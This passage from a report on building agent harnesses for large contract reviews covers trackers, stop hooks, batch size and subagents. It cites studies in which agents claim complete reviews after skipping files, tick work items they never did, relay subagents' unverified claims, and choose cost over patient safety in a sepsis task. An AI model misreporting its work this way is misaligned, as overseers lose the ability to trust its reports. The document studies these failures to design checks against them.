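The gain for the larger gpt-oss model is substantial, while the gain in accuracy for Tongyi DeepResearch amounts to about five questions. The tracker seems to have helped because the agent knew which conditions were still open, not because it worked longer. With the tracker, the larger agent took fewer turns than before. Ko and colleagues also forced the larger ReAct agent to keep searching without the tracker, for about 27 extra turns on average. This reduced unsupported answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%.

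The figures for unsupported answers need some caution, because gpt-oss-120b was both the judge and, in the most successful test, the tracker. But human reviewers found the judge's decisions 93% accurate, and a different model, GPT-5, marked the answers as correct or incorrect. A bigger concern is that the tests involved only a few conditions, so the results may not hold for a job with 1,200 contracts. LiveLedger also didn't rely on the agent to tick off its own items, so an ordinary to-do list may well help less.

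Other experiments show that agents can ignore information they are given. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a search tool that kept failing. Telling them the limit on actions changed when they stopped, but they mostly used every action allowed, answering at the eighth when the limit was eight and at the sixteenth when it was 16. In an exploratory test, three small models also saw a running count but didn't use it to decide when to stop. These agents stopped too late rather than too early, but an agent could ignore a displayed count of open contracts in the same way.

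Wang and colleagues found something similar when they had a model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents use such evidence.

*Bridging Thought and Action* (Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated robot to test whether forcing an agent to follow its plan improves its results. In one version, the plan stayed in the model's memory but the model could ignore it. In the other, the harness allowed only the tool that the plan specified for the current step, unless the agent made a new plan. On the hardest task, the robot had to follow a person, memorise a landmark and later lead the person back to it. The table gives the number of successes out of 20 attempts.

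| Model | Plan not stored | Plan stored | Plan stored and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Kimi-K2 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Storing the plan added two successes across 80 attempts, and enforcing it added nine more. Even the difference of nine could be due to chance, and Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as only indicative. Still, the pattern suggests that weaker models gain most from enforcement. In a contract review the order rarely matters, so there is little reason to dictate each step, but the harness does need to enforce the condition for stopping.

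### Code that refuses to end the run

Claude Code can do this with a hook, a script that the harness runs at a set point. Anthropic's *Claude Code Documentation Map*, updated in November 2026, shows that the best-practices page recommends a hook on the Stop event, which occurs when the model is about to finish its turn. The script can check the work list for entries that are pending or in progress. If it finds any, it exits with code 2 and a message naming them, and the harness makes the model continue. Anthropic also lists a TaskCompleted event, so a similar script can check the evidence each time the model tries to mark a task complete.

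A badly written hook can keep an agent running forever, for instance if the agent can't open one of the contracts. Anthropic provides a flag, `stop_hook_active`, which is set when an earlier block is already keeping the agent at work. Letting the agent stop whenever the flag is set would prevent an endless loop, but an agent with 900 open contracts could then quit the second time it tried to stop. A script that compares the number of open entries with the number at the last attempt to stop would be better. If the number has fallen, the agent continues. If it hasn't changed after, say, three attempts, the script marks the remaining entries as failed, with the reason, and lets the run end.

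*Omni-Decision* (2026) uses a comparable rule for agents that answer questions from several kinds of media. When the agent chooses to finish, the system checks its draft answer against a ledger of collected evidence. If the check fails, the system notes in the ledger what evidence is missing or in conflict as the next thing to resolve. The run ends without an answer only if no available action could make progress, in which case the system reports that the evidence is insufficient.

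Preventing an agent from stopping while entries are open could make matters worse if nothing checks the evidence, because the agent can tick every entry without doing the work. Unfinished items would then be recorded as done instead of showing as open. *Bounded Loops* (2026) therefore proposes that a check the working agent can't write to should decide when a job is complete. The paper adds that someone still has to measure how often this check accepts bad work. The company could do so before the review starts by submitting 100 deliberately false results, such as clauses copied from the wrong contract, and counting how many the check accepts.

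## Choosing how many items to give an agent at once

The harness also has to set how many contracts the agent gets at a time. A batch is a group of items that one agent or one model call handles together. Larger batches can save money, because the harness sends the instructions once per batch instead of once per contract. But they also make the model more likely to skip a contract or read it carelessly.

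### What happens to items in a large batch

*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) found that as batches grew in a grammar correction task, all four tested models made fewer unnecessary changes but left more real errors in place. The paper suggests that this happens because a model's attention mechanism weighs the parts of its input against one another, so each item in a larger batch competes with more text. A model looking for rare clauses might likewise raise fewer false alarms but miss more clauses.

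Models also write less about each item when given several at once. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that batching cut output by 83–88%, and treats this mostly as a benefit because reasoning models often write too much about easy questions. Writing less is riskier when a definition on page 3 changes the meaning of a clause on page 40.

Models given many items at once do the least explicit work on the later ones. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, asked models which of two labels was more common in a set of short texts, and counted how many of the texts each model's written reasoning mentioned. The reasoning mentioned nearly all of the texts when there were 100 or 200, but under 20% when there were 2,000. In 72% of the 222 wrong answers they read by hand, the reasoning mostly covered texts from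 the beginning of the set and typically stopped within the first 200. Telling models to process every text, or to work through them in groups, didn't reliably help. Written reasoning can leave out texts the model took into account, but accuracy also depended heavily on order, and models generally did best when the texts with the more common label came first.

An answer can also be matched to the wrong item. If a prompt asks only for a list of answers in item order and the model skips the seventh contract, every later answer is off by one. Asking for the identifier beside each answer makes the gap visible. The check that looks up each quoted clause catches many of the remaining mix-ups, but not those between contracts with the same standard wording.

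How the software handles items missing from a model's output also matters. In *Likert or Not* (2025), models that ranked documents together sometimes left out some documents' identifiers. If retries didn't help, the researchers gave the missing document the lowest rank and a relevance score of zero. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but in the contract review the same default would record an unread contract as having no liability clause.

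### Answers that depend on the rest of the batch

Even when every item gets an answer, that answer may depend on the other items in the batch. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models judge the same 2,000 items in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into new batches. On two tasks with many borderline cases, rating harmful comments and grading short answers, 11–22% of decisions changed. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. Agreement with human labels barely changed, because the decisions shifted in both directions. On the easier task of assigning star ratings to reviews, only 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed.

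The researchers then edited batches partway through. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. Taking a majority vote over nine different orders of each batch required nine times as many runs and still left more than half of the changes. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, had the same problem to a lesser degree, with 6–15% of decisions changing. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time.

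*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) compared giving models one study at a time with giving them 20 when they chose studies for literature reviews. Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of decisions for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.3–14.0% for GPT-5-mini, depending on the review. In one review, Llama's overall score rose from 0.37 to 0.46 even though 85 decisions got worse and only 29 improved. The score gave extra weight to finding relevant studies, so it didn't reflect most of the decisions that got worse.

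Judging items one after another in the same conversation may not avoid this. In a test in *AMEL* (2026) that put clearly good items first and clearly bad ones last, the probability of a "no" rose from 0.07 at the third item to 1.0 by the fourteenth. The later items deserved a "no" anyway, so this doesn't prove that earlier answers caused the drift. The researchers found no significant drift when they interleaved the items. Mixing the order is therefore an easy precaution if a folder groups similar contracts together.

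### How many items are too many

The broadest test is by Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. They gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items in one prompt and asked for a combined answer, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model in a comparison group had answered correctly when given one item at a time. Results got slightly worse at around 20 to 100 items and clearly worse above 200. At 2,000, every model was right less than 20% of the time.

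The collapse looks worse than it was for individual items because the combined answer had to be exactly right. If a model gets 99.9% of items right and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of making no errors in 100 items but only a 14% chance in 2,000.

A second version of the test, run on 12 of the models, is closer to the contract review because it required an answer for each item. In 171 of 4,620 runs, the model answered only the first items. Almost all of these runs had 500 items or more. Judging from the test's design, about 1,260 runs were that large, so roughly 13% of them failed this way. The model suggested working in batches in only 27 of the 171 failed runs.

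Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, make the best case for large batches. They had eight models classify 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. For six of the eight, accuracy with 100 tweets per batch was within two percentage points of accuracy with one tweet, while token costs fell by more than 80%. The other two, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, lost 27–36 points at the largest sizes, and much of their output was unusable. The researchers ran each condition only once and caution that the results may not carry over to longer documents. Accuracy can also stay stable while many individual decisions change, as the grading experiment showed.

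In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 790 research abstracts at once and repeated each test ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro still found 98% of the relevant abstracts at 790, while GPT-5 returned no usable table at 400. GPT-5 mini returned correctly formatted tables at 400 but found only 48% of the relevant abstracts, down from 88% at 200. Counting the rows in those tables would not have revealed the drop. Smaller batches weren't always better. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% of the relevant abstracts when given one at a time and 98% in batches of 200.

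Omissions can also rise while the reported score stays flat, as in these results from *Best of Both Worlds* (2026):

| Batch size | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| Items with no prediction | 2.9% | 3.8% | 6.3% | 8% | 41.5% |
| Cost | $7.00 | $4.80 | $4.10 | $3.70 | $3.40 |

The F1 of 83% can't have counted missing items as errors, because 41.5% of the items were missing. The batch sizes are out of date, since the study compared its costs with GPT-3.5, a very old model, and some batches may have been too large for the context window.

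Harder tasks seem to need smaller batches. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), the average accuracy of three Qwen3 models fell sharply once batches reached about 16 items for sorting news, but about eight for maths problems. *Scalable LLM-based Coding of Dialogue in Healthcare Simulation* (2026) found that performance declined steadily as batches grew, with a correlation of −0.88 between batch size and F1.

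### Number of items or length of text?

A batch of 50 contracts has both more items and more text than a batch of five, and setting a limit requires knowing which of these lowers success. Chen and colleagues separated the two by adding irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. For a given number of items, success rates stayed about the same. Across their runs, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. When they held the number of items fixed, length had no significant correlation with success.

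Pipal and colleagues found something similar when they asked more questions about each tweet. Asking 25 questions instead of one reduced accuracy by 1.6–6.1 points for seven of the eight models. A four-question prompt padded with background text to the length of the 25-question prompt did as well as the ordinary four-question prompt. Adding instructions can have a similar effect. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier study that gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules at once. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply.

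A model can drop items from a list even when the text is very short. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to put US presidents in order. The model dropped at least one name in 42 of 200 trials, but never when the list had ten names or fewer.

So a large context window is not a good reason to choose a large batch. But length probably matters more for contracts than it did in these tests. A 6,000-token contract is about 44 times as long as the average item in the padding test, and a model can ignore repeated sentences about green grass more easily than pages of relevant clauses. It makes sense to limit both the number of contracts and the total tokens in a batch.

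### What batching saves

Suppose there are N items of t tokens each, the instructions take f tokens, and each batch has b items. If the model reads a whole batch in a single call, the total input is:

N(t + f/b)

The model reads every item once whatever the batch size, but it reads the instructions once per batch. Batching can therefore reduce only the instruction reading, and a batch of b items removes 1 − 1/b of it compared with giving the agent one item at a time. A batch of 10 items achieves 90% of the largest possible reduction, and a batch of 50 achieves 98%.

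Agents often work differently. They open one file, process it and open the next, while the earlier files stay in the conversation. The first call contains f + t tokens, the second f + 2t, and the last f + bt. Averaged over the batch, each call contains f + t(b+1)/2 tokens, so the total is:

N(f + t(b+1)/2)

This grows with b, so without caching, a batch size of one is cheapest in the step-by-step design. Starting with an empty context after each batch, or giving each batch to a new subagent, limits the growth.

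With caching, the provider stores the beginning of a prompt and charges less when later calls reuse it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* gives the launch prices for a model that normally cost $15 per million input tokens. Storing a million tokens cost $18.75, or 1.25 times the normal price, and reusing them cost $1.50, or a tenth of it. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) gives newer list prices.

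The table applies these ratios to 1,200 contracts of 6,000 tokens each, with 4,000 tokens of instructions. The figures are in millions of input tokens, with cached tokens converted to their equivalent at the normal price.

| Batch size | Single call | Single call, cached instructions | Step by step | Step by step, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 44.4 | 12.7 |
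| 50 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 188.4 | 27.1 |

With cached instructions, reading one contract per call costs the same as reading ten per call without caching. Reading ten per call with caching saves only about another 6%. Caching also makes the step-by-step design much cheaper, but at 50 contracts it still costs about three and a half times as much as starting a new conversation for each contract. For the cache to work, the instructions must come first and stay identical, and each call must come before the cached copy expires. These figures exclude the model's output, which costs extra and also lengthens the conversation in the step-by-step design.

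Very large requests can also cost more per token. In October 2025, Anthropic charged its long-context rates for the whole request if the input, including cached tokens, exceeded 200,000 tokens. A batch of 33 of these contracts would have exceeded that threshold.

Larger batches make more sense when the items are short. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each tweet takes 50, going from 10 to 50 tweets per call cuts the input per tweet from 250 tokens to 90. For the contracts, a batch of about ten already achieves most of the saving, while the risk of omission keeps growing with batch size.

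### Testing batch sizes before the job

The evidence doesn't point to one safe batch size for every job, and newer models may handle larger batches than the models in these studies. The company can test different sizes in a pilot on contracts with known answers. For example, a lawyer could check 100 contracts, including some long and unusual ones, and the agent could then process them in batches of 1, 5, 10 and 20. The company should test each size several times, regrouping the contracts at random each time, with the same model, instructions and tools as the real job.

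Code then compares the identifiers in each output with those in the batch and counts the missing, repeated and unknown ones. The company also compares the answers with the lawyer's and with the agent's own answers at a batch size of one. Hida and colleagues recommend such a single-item sample before adopting batching. The best batch size is the largest one that loses no identifiers and gives no more wrong answers than single items do. If even single items go missing, the cause is something other than batch size, perhaps the tools or the instructions.

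Even if a pilot processes 100 contracts three times without losing any, the full job could still lose about 12 of its 1,200. The number could be higher because the three runs reuse the same contracts and one truncated output can lose many items at once. The harness should therefore compare identifiers after every batch in the full job too, mark any missing contracts as pending, and retry them in a smaller batch. Smaller batches also leave less work to repeat after an interruption.

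### Items that have to be compared

A model needs to see several items at once to answer some questions, such as which of two contract versions is newer, whether two clauses conflict or which of five bids is best. Comparison can also help when the questions are independent. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) had a model review several answers together so that it could spot errors by comparing them. Accuracy was highest with 16 items at a time for detecting spam messages, but with two to four for difficult science questions. If the items were too different, the comparison added noise.

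Random batches usually separate related contracts. With 1,200 contracts in batches of ten, any two have a 0.75% chance of landing in the same batch. The company should first group contracts by a field that code can match, such as the supplier or parent company, and keep each group together. If a group is too large for one batch, the agent can read each contract separately and save a short record of the relevant terms. Code can then sort the records and pick out likely conflicts, so the agent only has to compare the full text of those few contracts.

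## Deciding whether to split the work among subagents

Batch size sets how many contracts a model handles before it starts again with an empty context, but not which agent handles the next batch. One agent can work through the batches in turn, or an orchestrator can hand them to many subagents, usually at the same time, which is called fan-out.

Splitting a long list among subagents should help. A subagent that starts fresh doesn't have 300 earlier contracts in its context when it reads the next one. Its assignment is short and has a clear end, and 20 subagents can finish sooner than one. But extra agents cost money, every handover can lose details, and the orchestrator has to report on work it didn't do.

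### Reviews with and without subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment, separate from the runs behind the main OverclaimBench results. Six models, three each from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families, did the same five review jobs under two conditions. In one condition, the researchers prompted the agent to use subagents for "substantive portions of the work" and to combine their findings itself. In the other, they prompted it to do everything alone. Each model did each job 20 times per condition, for 1,200 runs, and the agents followed the instruction in every run.

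On average, agents with subagents touched 97.3% of the files, compared with 86.9% for agents working alone. They also read more of the lines (87.3% vs. 67.0%) and reported more of the planted defects (69.6% vs. 49.9%). Every model improved on all three measures.

The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. Among those that remained, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. These percentages have different bases, so it helps to convert them into numbers of runs:

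| Outcome | Subagents forbidden (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Missed files and admitted it | 66 | 12 |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 69 | 85 |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 207 | 98 |

Requiring subagents reduced the number of misleading reports (the last two rows combined) from 276 to 183. Explicit false claims fell by more than half, while silent omissions rose slightly. Honest admissions also fell, from 66 to 12.

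Among reports that mentioned no gap, the share in which the agent had touched every file rose from 48% (258 of 534) to 69% (405 of 588). Even at the higher rate, almost a third of these reports failed to mention missed files.

The higher misleading share doesn't prove that delegating makes an agent less honest. The two percentages describe different sets of incomplete runs, and subagents may have completed the very reviews in which an agent working alone would have admitted a gap. The main agent may also lack information about what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The experiment doesn't show how much either explanation contributed. Most of the change came from the Claude models, whose misleading share rose from 65% to 88%. The GPT models' share was already 95% and rose to 98%.

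The benefit also varied by model. With subagents, Claude Opus 5's incomplete reviews fell from 28 to six, and the share of defects it reported rose from 69.7% to 95.7%. GPT-5.6-terra's incomplete reviews fell from 75 to 64, a difference that could be due to chance.

A user who wants subagents may have to ask for them. In the main OverclaimBench runs, where the prompts left the choice open, Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44, but Opus 5 and the GPT models never did.

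The experiment tested a fairly loose form of delegation. The main agent decided how to divide the files, and the instruction didn't require a work list or a check that every file was assigned. A harness that assigns items from a fixed list might do better. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it, because an agent with several helpers usually does more work in total than an agent alone.

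### Building a program with and without subagents

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared the two arrangements at equal cost, but on a different kind of job. The agents had to build a whole program or library, and were scored on the share of hidden tests their code passed.

The researchers drew 30 random tasks from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. NL2Repo gives the agent a written description of a Python library. ProgramBench also gives it a working copy of the program to be rebuilt, which it can run to compare outputs. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and either worked alone or could start up to 20 subagents at a time. Those that could use subagents typically started seven to ten.

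| Benchmark and model | Score, alone | Score, with subagents | Cost, alone | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents added about 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. When Lyu and colleagues compared scores at the same spending, the single agent did as well or better. They priced all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so the dollar figures for the newer two effectively compare token use. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna running the subagents, the team scored about two points below a single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

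The gains are small compared with the noise. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and one task accounted for 2.5 of the 4.7 points gained with GPT-6.1 Sol. But all four comparisons showed a gain, and the gain on ProgramBench was larger on hard tasks. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the median gain was 8.4 points on hard tasks and 1.0 on the others.

Lyu and colleagues then looked at why subagents helped on 16 hard tasks, where using subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points. They read 17 of the single agent's runs by hand. In all 17, the agent had stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. On a task involving a database tool, for example, the agent's checks had never connected to a database.

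So they gave a single agent an extra instruction to try out every part of the original program first and record the results. This raised its average score by 6.7 points, about three-quarters of the gain from subagents, and added 50% to the cost, compared with 275% for subagents. On one task, the single agent's score rose from 47% to 75%, compared with 77% for the team. A few such tasks account for much of the average gain, since the median gain was only 1.3 points with the instruction and 4.9 with subagents.

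The instruction helped the newer models only a little. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked longer before stopping, and subagents added only 2.8 points to its average on the hard tasks. Subagents may therefore help less as models improve, so a team that measured a large gain with last year's model should measure again.

A single agent can also get a fresh context without subagents, by starting a new session. On three long tasks, the researchers took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued it in two ways. One agent resumed its old conversation, while the other started a new, empty conversation every three hours. The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, although most comparisons ended with similar scores. In the clearest case, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and after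 six hours its program passed no more tests than before. The fresh sessions checked more of the program, and it passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

A new team of subagents starting from the same code made gains faster than the fresh sessions did, but its gains were no larger for the same money.

### Why separate items are easier to split

Programs are hard to divide because their parts have to work together. When Lyu and colleagues had a team of agents rebuild the interpreter for the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. A version written by a single agent passed 76 tests that the team's version failed. Of these, 69 depended on the call stack, the core's record of which functions are running. Two libraries needed access to it, but no agent had provided that access.

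Changes to shared code can also break parts that already worked. On another task, the main agent added an error check that rejected valid programs, and its 27 follow-up tests missed the problem because they all used one-line programs. Two of 30 long multi-agent runs ended with a program that couldn't be built, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs.

Most contracts in the hypothetical company's review don't have this problem. The answer for contract 0388 goes into its own row, and its correctness doesn't depend on how contract 0389 is handled. If a subagent fails, the harness can give its batch to another one without changing the finished rows. The work list also shows when the job is complete, whereas an agent building a program has to judge that for itself.

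Lyu and colleagues' results fit this distinction. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules written in parallel could pass as soon as they were finished. After five minutes, the team had passed 47.2% of the tests, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so nothing could pass until an agent had connected the parts, and the team had no early lead.

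The OverclaimBench reviews lie somewhere in between. An agent can read each file separately, but some of the planted defects were visible only to a reader who combined lines from several files. Agents with subagents still reported more defects overall, probably because they and their subagents read far more of the relevant lines. But if two halves of a defect go to different subagents, each half may look harmless, and the orchestrator can connect them only if both subagents report what they saw.

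### One agent for each document

In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) tested the most thorough split, with a separate subagent for every document. A coordinator turns the user's question into a shared list of facts to look for. Each subagent searches only its own document for them, and another model merges the findings into one answer. A subagent must search at least twice before reporting that a fact is missing.

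The test used 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers. Each question came with about 11 documents totaling 200,000 to 250,000 tokens, and a correct answer required evidence from every document. The comparison systems were a model that received all the documents at once and two versions of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the collection and gives the model only the best-matching passages. Ordinary RAG searches once, while the agentic version lets a single agent search repeatedly. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

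| Design | Average score | Perfect answers | Cost per question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 68.0 | 31.4% | $0.273 | 45.6 s |
| One subagent per document | 58.1 | 18.6% | $0.103 | 54.8 s |
| Ordinary RAG | 33.0 | 13.7% | $0.080 | 42.6 s |
| One agent searching all documents | 32.8 | 8.8% | $0.098 | 40.6 s |

Using one subagent per document scored about 25 points higher than either search system and cost slightly more. The difference was largest on academic papers, where it scored 60.0, compared with 16.8 for the single searching agent. A search across the whole collection returns the best-matching passages, which may all come from a few documents. Assigning a subagent to each document guarantees that every document is searched.

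The two designs had different step limits, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the work among subagents. The single agent could take only ten steps for about 11 documents, so it couldn't have searched each one separately. The subagents could take five steps each, or about 55 in total. A single agent that had about 55 steps and worked through the documents one by one might have come much closer to the subagents' results, but Akay and colleagues didn't test that design.

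The model that received everything at once scored highest, so splitting wasn't necessary for quality on collections of this size. Splitting did cut the cost by 62%, mostly because the subagents ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The total number of tokens fell by only about a fifth. Cheaper models seem more useful for finding facts in a document than they were for writing parts of a program, although the researchers suspect that using one here also explains part of the lower score. The models in this test are now old, and the differences might be larger or smaller with newer ones.

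A collection can grow too large to fit in one prompt. At 6,000 tokens each, the 1,200 contracts total 7.2 million tokens, about seven times a one-million-token context window.

### Problems that no subagent owns

Dividing a job can also leave nobody responsible for the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving the same software task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders. The manager split the task into eight parts and gave one to each coder.

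In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

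Teams usually made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two weaker models. On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team using the same model will do.

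Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents led teams by 24 points on the sepsis task, but the lead shrank to 4 points after controlling for these behaviours. This statistical association doesn't prove the cause, and on the news task the same explanation held up consistently for only one model.

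Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams set up this way did as well as single agents. Other remedies were less reliable. A group chat helped only sometimes, and having agents review one another's work did little, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety still left teams behind single agents.

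The experiment covered only Claude models and measured safety choices, not skipped items. But complete coverage also has to be judged across the whole job. A subagent that has finished its ten contracts has no particular reason to check on the other 1,190. If one of its contracts leaves liability to a separate framework agreement, it might also record "no such clause" and move on, because that agreement is in another subagent's batch or isn't on the list at all.

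The company should therefore keep responsibility for the full list in one place. Code can do most of the checking by comparing identifiers. For cases like the framework agreement, each subagent needs an instruction to report any document it needs but doesn't have, and one agent or person needs the authority to reopen the item. Asking every subagent to "make sure nothing is missed" probably wouldn't be enough.

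### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to consider merging many of their subagents into one agent. Anthropic found that companies often give each department or type of problem its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart. In several deployments, a single agent that loaded specialised instructions only when needed often produced better results than a set of subagents, and was often cheaper and faster. One company had a dozen specialist subagents behind its customer service agent, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

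According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news report on the article, one customer measured roughly double the speed after switching to a single agent. The report also lists lost details at handovers among the problems Anthropic describes. The customers are unnamed and the observations come from a vendor, so they carry less weight than the controlled experiments.

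Anthropic still recommends subagents when several tasks can run in parallel, each with a fresh context that nobody needs afterwards. It also recommends them when a growing context measurably harms one agent's work, or when an agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. A batch of contracts fits the first case well, because the company needs only the answers and the quoted clauses from each subagent's conversation.

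Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that systems with several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because the agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for one another. They often take longer too, so Anthropic describes thoroughness, not speed, as the main benefit of parallel work. In one of its experiments, agents with separate roles for planning, writing, testing and reviewing software spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

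Anthropic therefore recommends dividing work by the context it requires, not by the type of work. For the contracts, this means that one subagent should answer every question about a given contract. If the company also wants to know the notice period and the governing law, three specialists, one for each question, would each have to read all 1,200 contracts, or 21.6 million tokens in total. Subagents that each answer all three questions about their own contracts would read only 7.2 million in total.

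With this kind of split, the multiple of 3 to 10 probably overstates the extra token use. Separate contracts need few messages between agents, and the only context every subagent must duplicate is the instructions. With batches of ten, the step-by-step design with caching uses the equivalent of about 12.7 million input tokens, whether the 120 sessions run one after another or at the same time. If each contract's answer takes 150 tokens, an orchestrator that reads each one once adds 180,000 tokens, or less than 2%. Sequential and parallel sessions both get most of the saving from a fresh context, so for a job like this, parallel subagents mainly add speed.

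### A rule for deciding

The evidence supports splitting a job when its items are separate and too numerous for one context. It gives much less support for splitting a single connected piece of work. In practice, the decision can go in this order:

1. If all the items fit in one batch of a size that has passed a pilot, use one agent with a work list.
2. If some items depend on one another, keep those together. If nearly everything is connected, as in most programs, use one agent. When it stops too early or makes little progress, first try telling it to check more, or restart it with an empty context. Add subagents only if a hard task still needs them and the gain is worth the cost.
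3. If the items are separate but don't fit in one batch, start a fresh session for each batch. Keep the list outside all the sessions, and have code check each result.
4. Run the sessions at the same time only if the deadline requires it and the harness can keep track of them all.

The 1,200 contracts fail the first test by a wide margin, since the pilot suggested batches of about ten. Most are separate, and the company has already grouped the related ones. The third step therefore applies, and the review needs about 120 fresh sessions.

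Whether to run them in parallel depends on how soon the company needs the answers. If each contract takes two minutes, the whole review takes 40 hours in sequence and about two hours with 20 subagents at a time. But the first round of 20 subagents covers 200 contracts before anyone has seen a result. If the instructions contain a mistake, such as a definition of "damage" that leaves out late delivery, the subagents may have to redo all 200. It is safer to run one batch alone and have a lawyer read the ten answers before starting the rest.

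The company can check the decision on the 100 contracts its lawyer has already reviewed. It could run them once as ten fresh sessions in sequence and once through an orchestrator with ten subagents, then compare missing identifiers, wrong answers, cost and time. If both runs find the same clauses, the company can choose on price and speed. If the orchestrator loses answers that the sequential sessions kept, the handovers are causing the loss, and a simple program that starts one session per batch would be a better choice.

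The task list is still necessary when the work is split well. In OverclaimBench, subagents left 2.7% of files untouched. At that rate, they would leave about 32 of the company's 1,200 contracts untouched, and the orchestrator would probably not mention them.

A smaller job, such as reviewing the eight contracts of a newly acquired firm, needs none of this. The contracts total about 48,000 tokens and fit in a single batch, so one agent can read them all and code can check its eight answers against the list.

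## Assigning items to subagents

The company's review now consists of about 120 batches, and each one has to go to a subagent exactly once. Either a model or a program can hand them out. In a model-held loop, the orchestrator is an agent that decides turn by turn which subagent to start next and what to give it. In a program-held loop, ordinary code goes through the work list and starts a subagent for each batch.

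### When a model holds the loop

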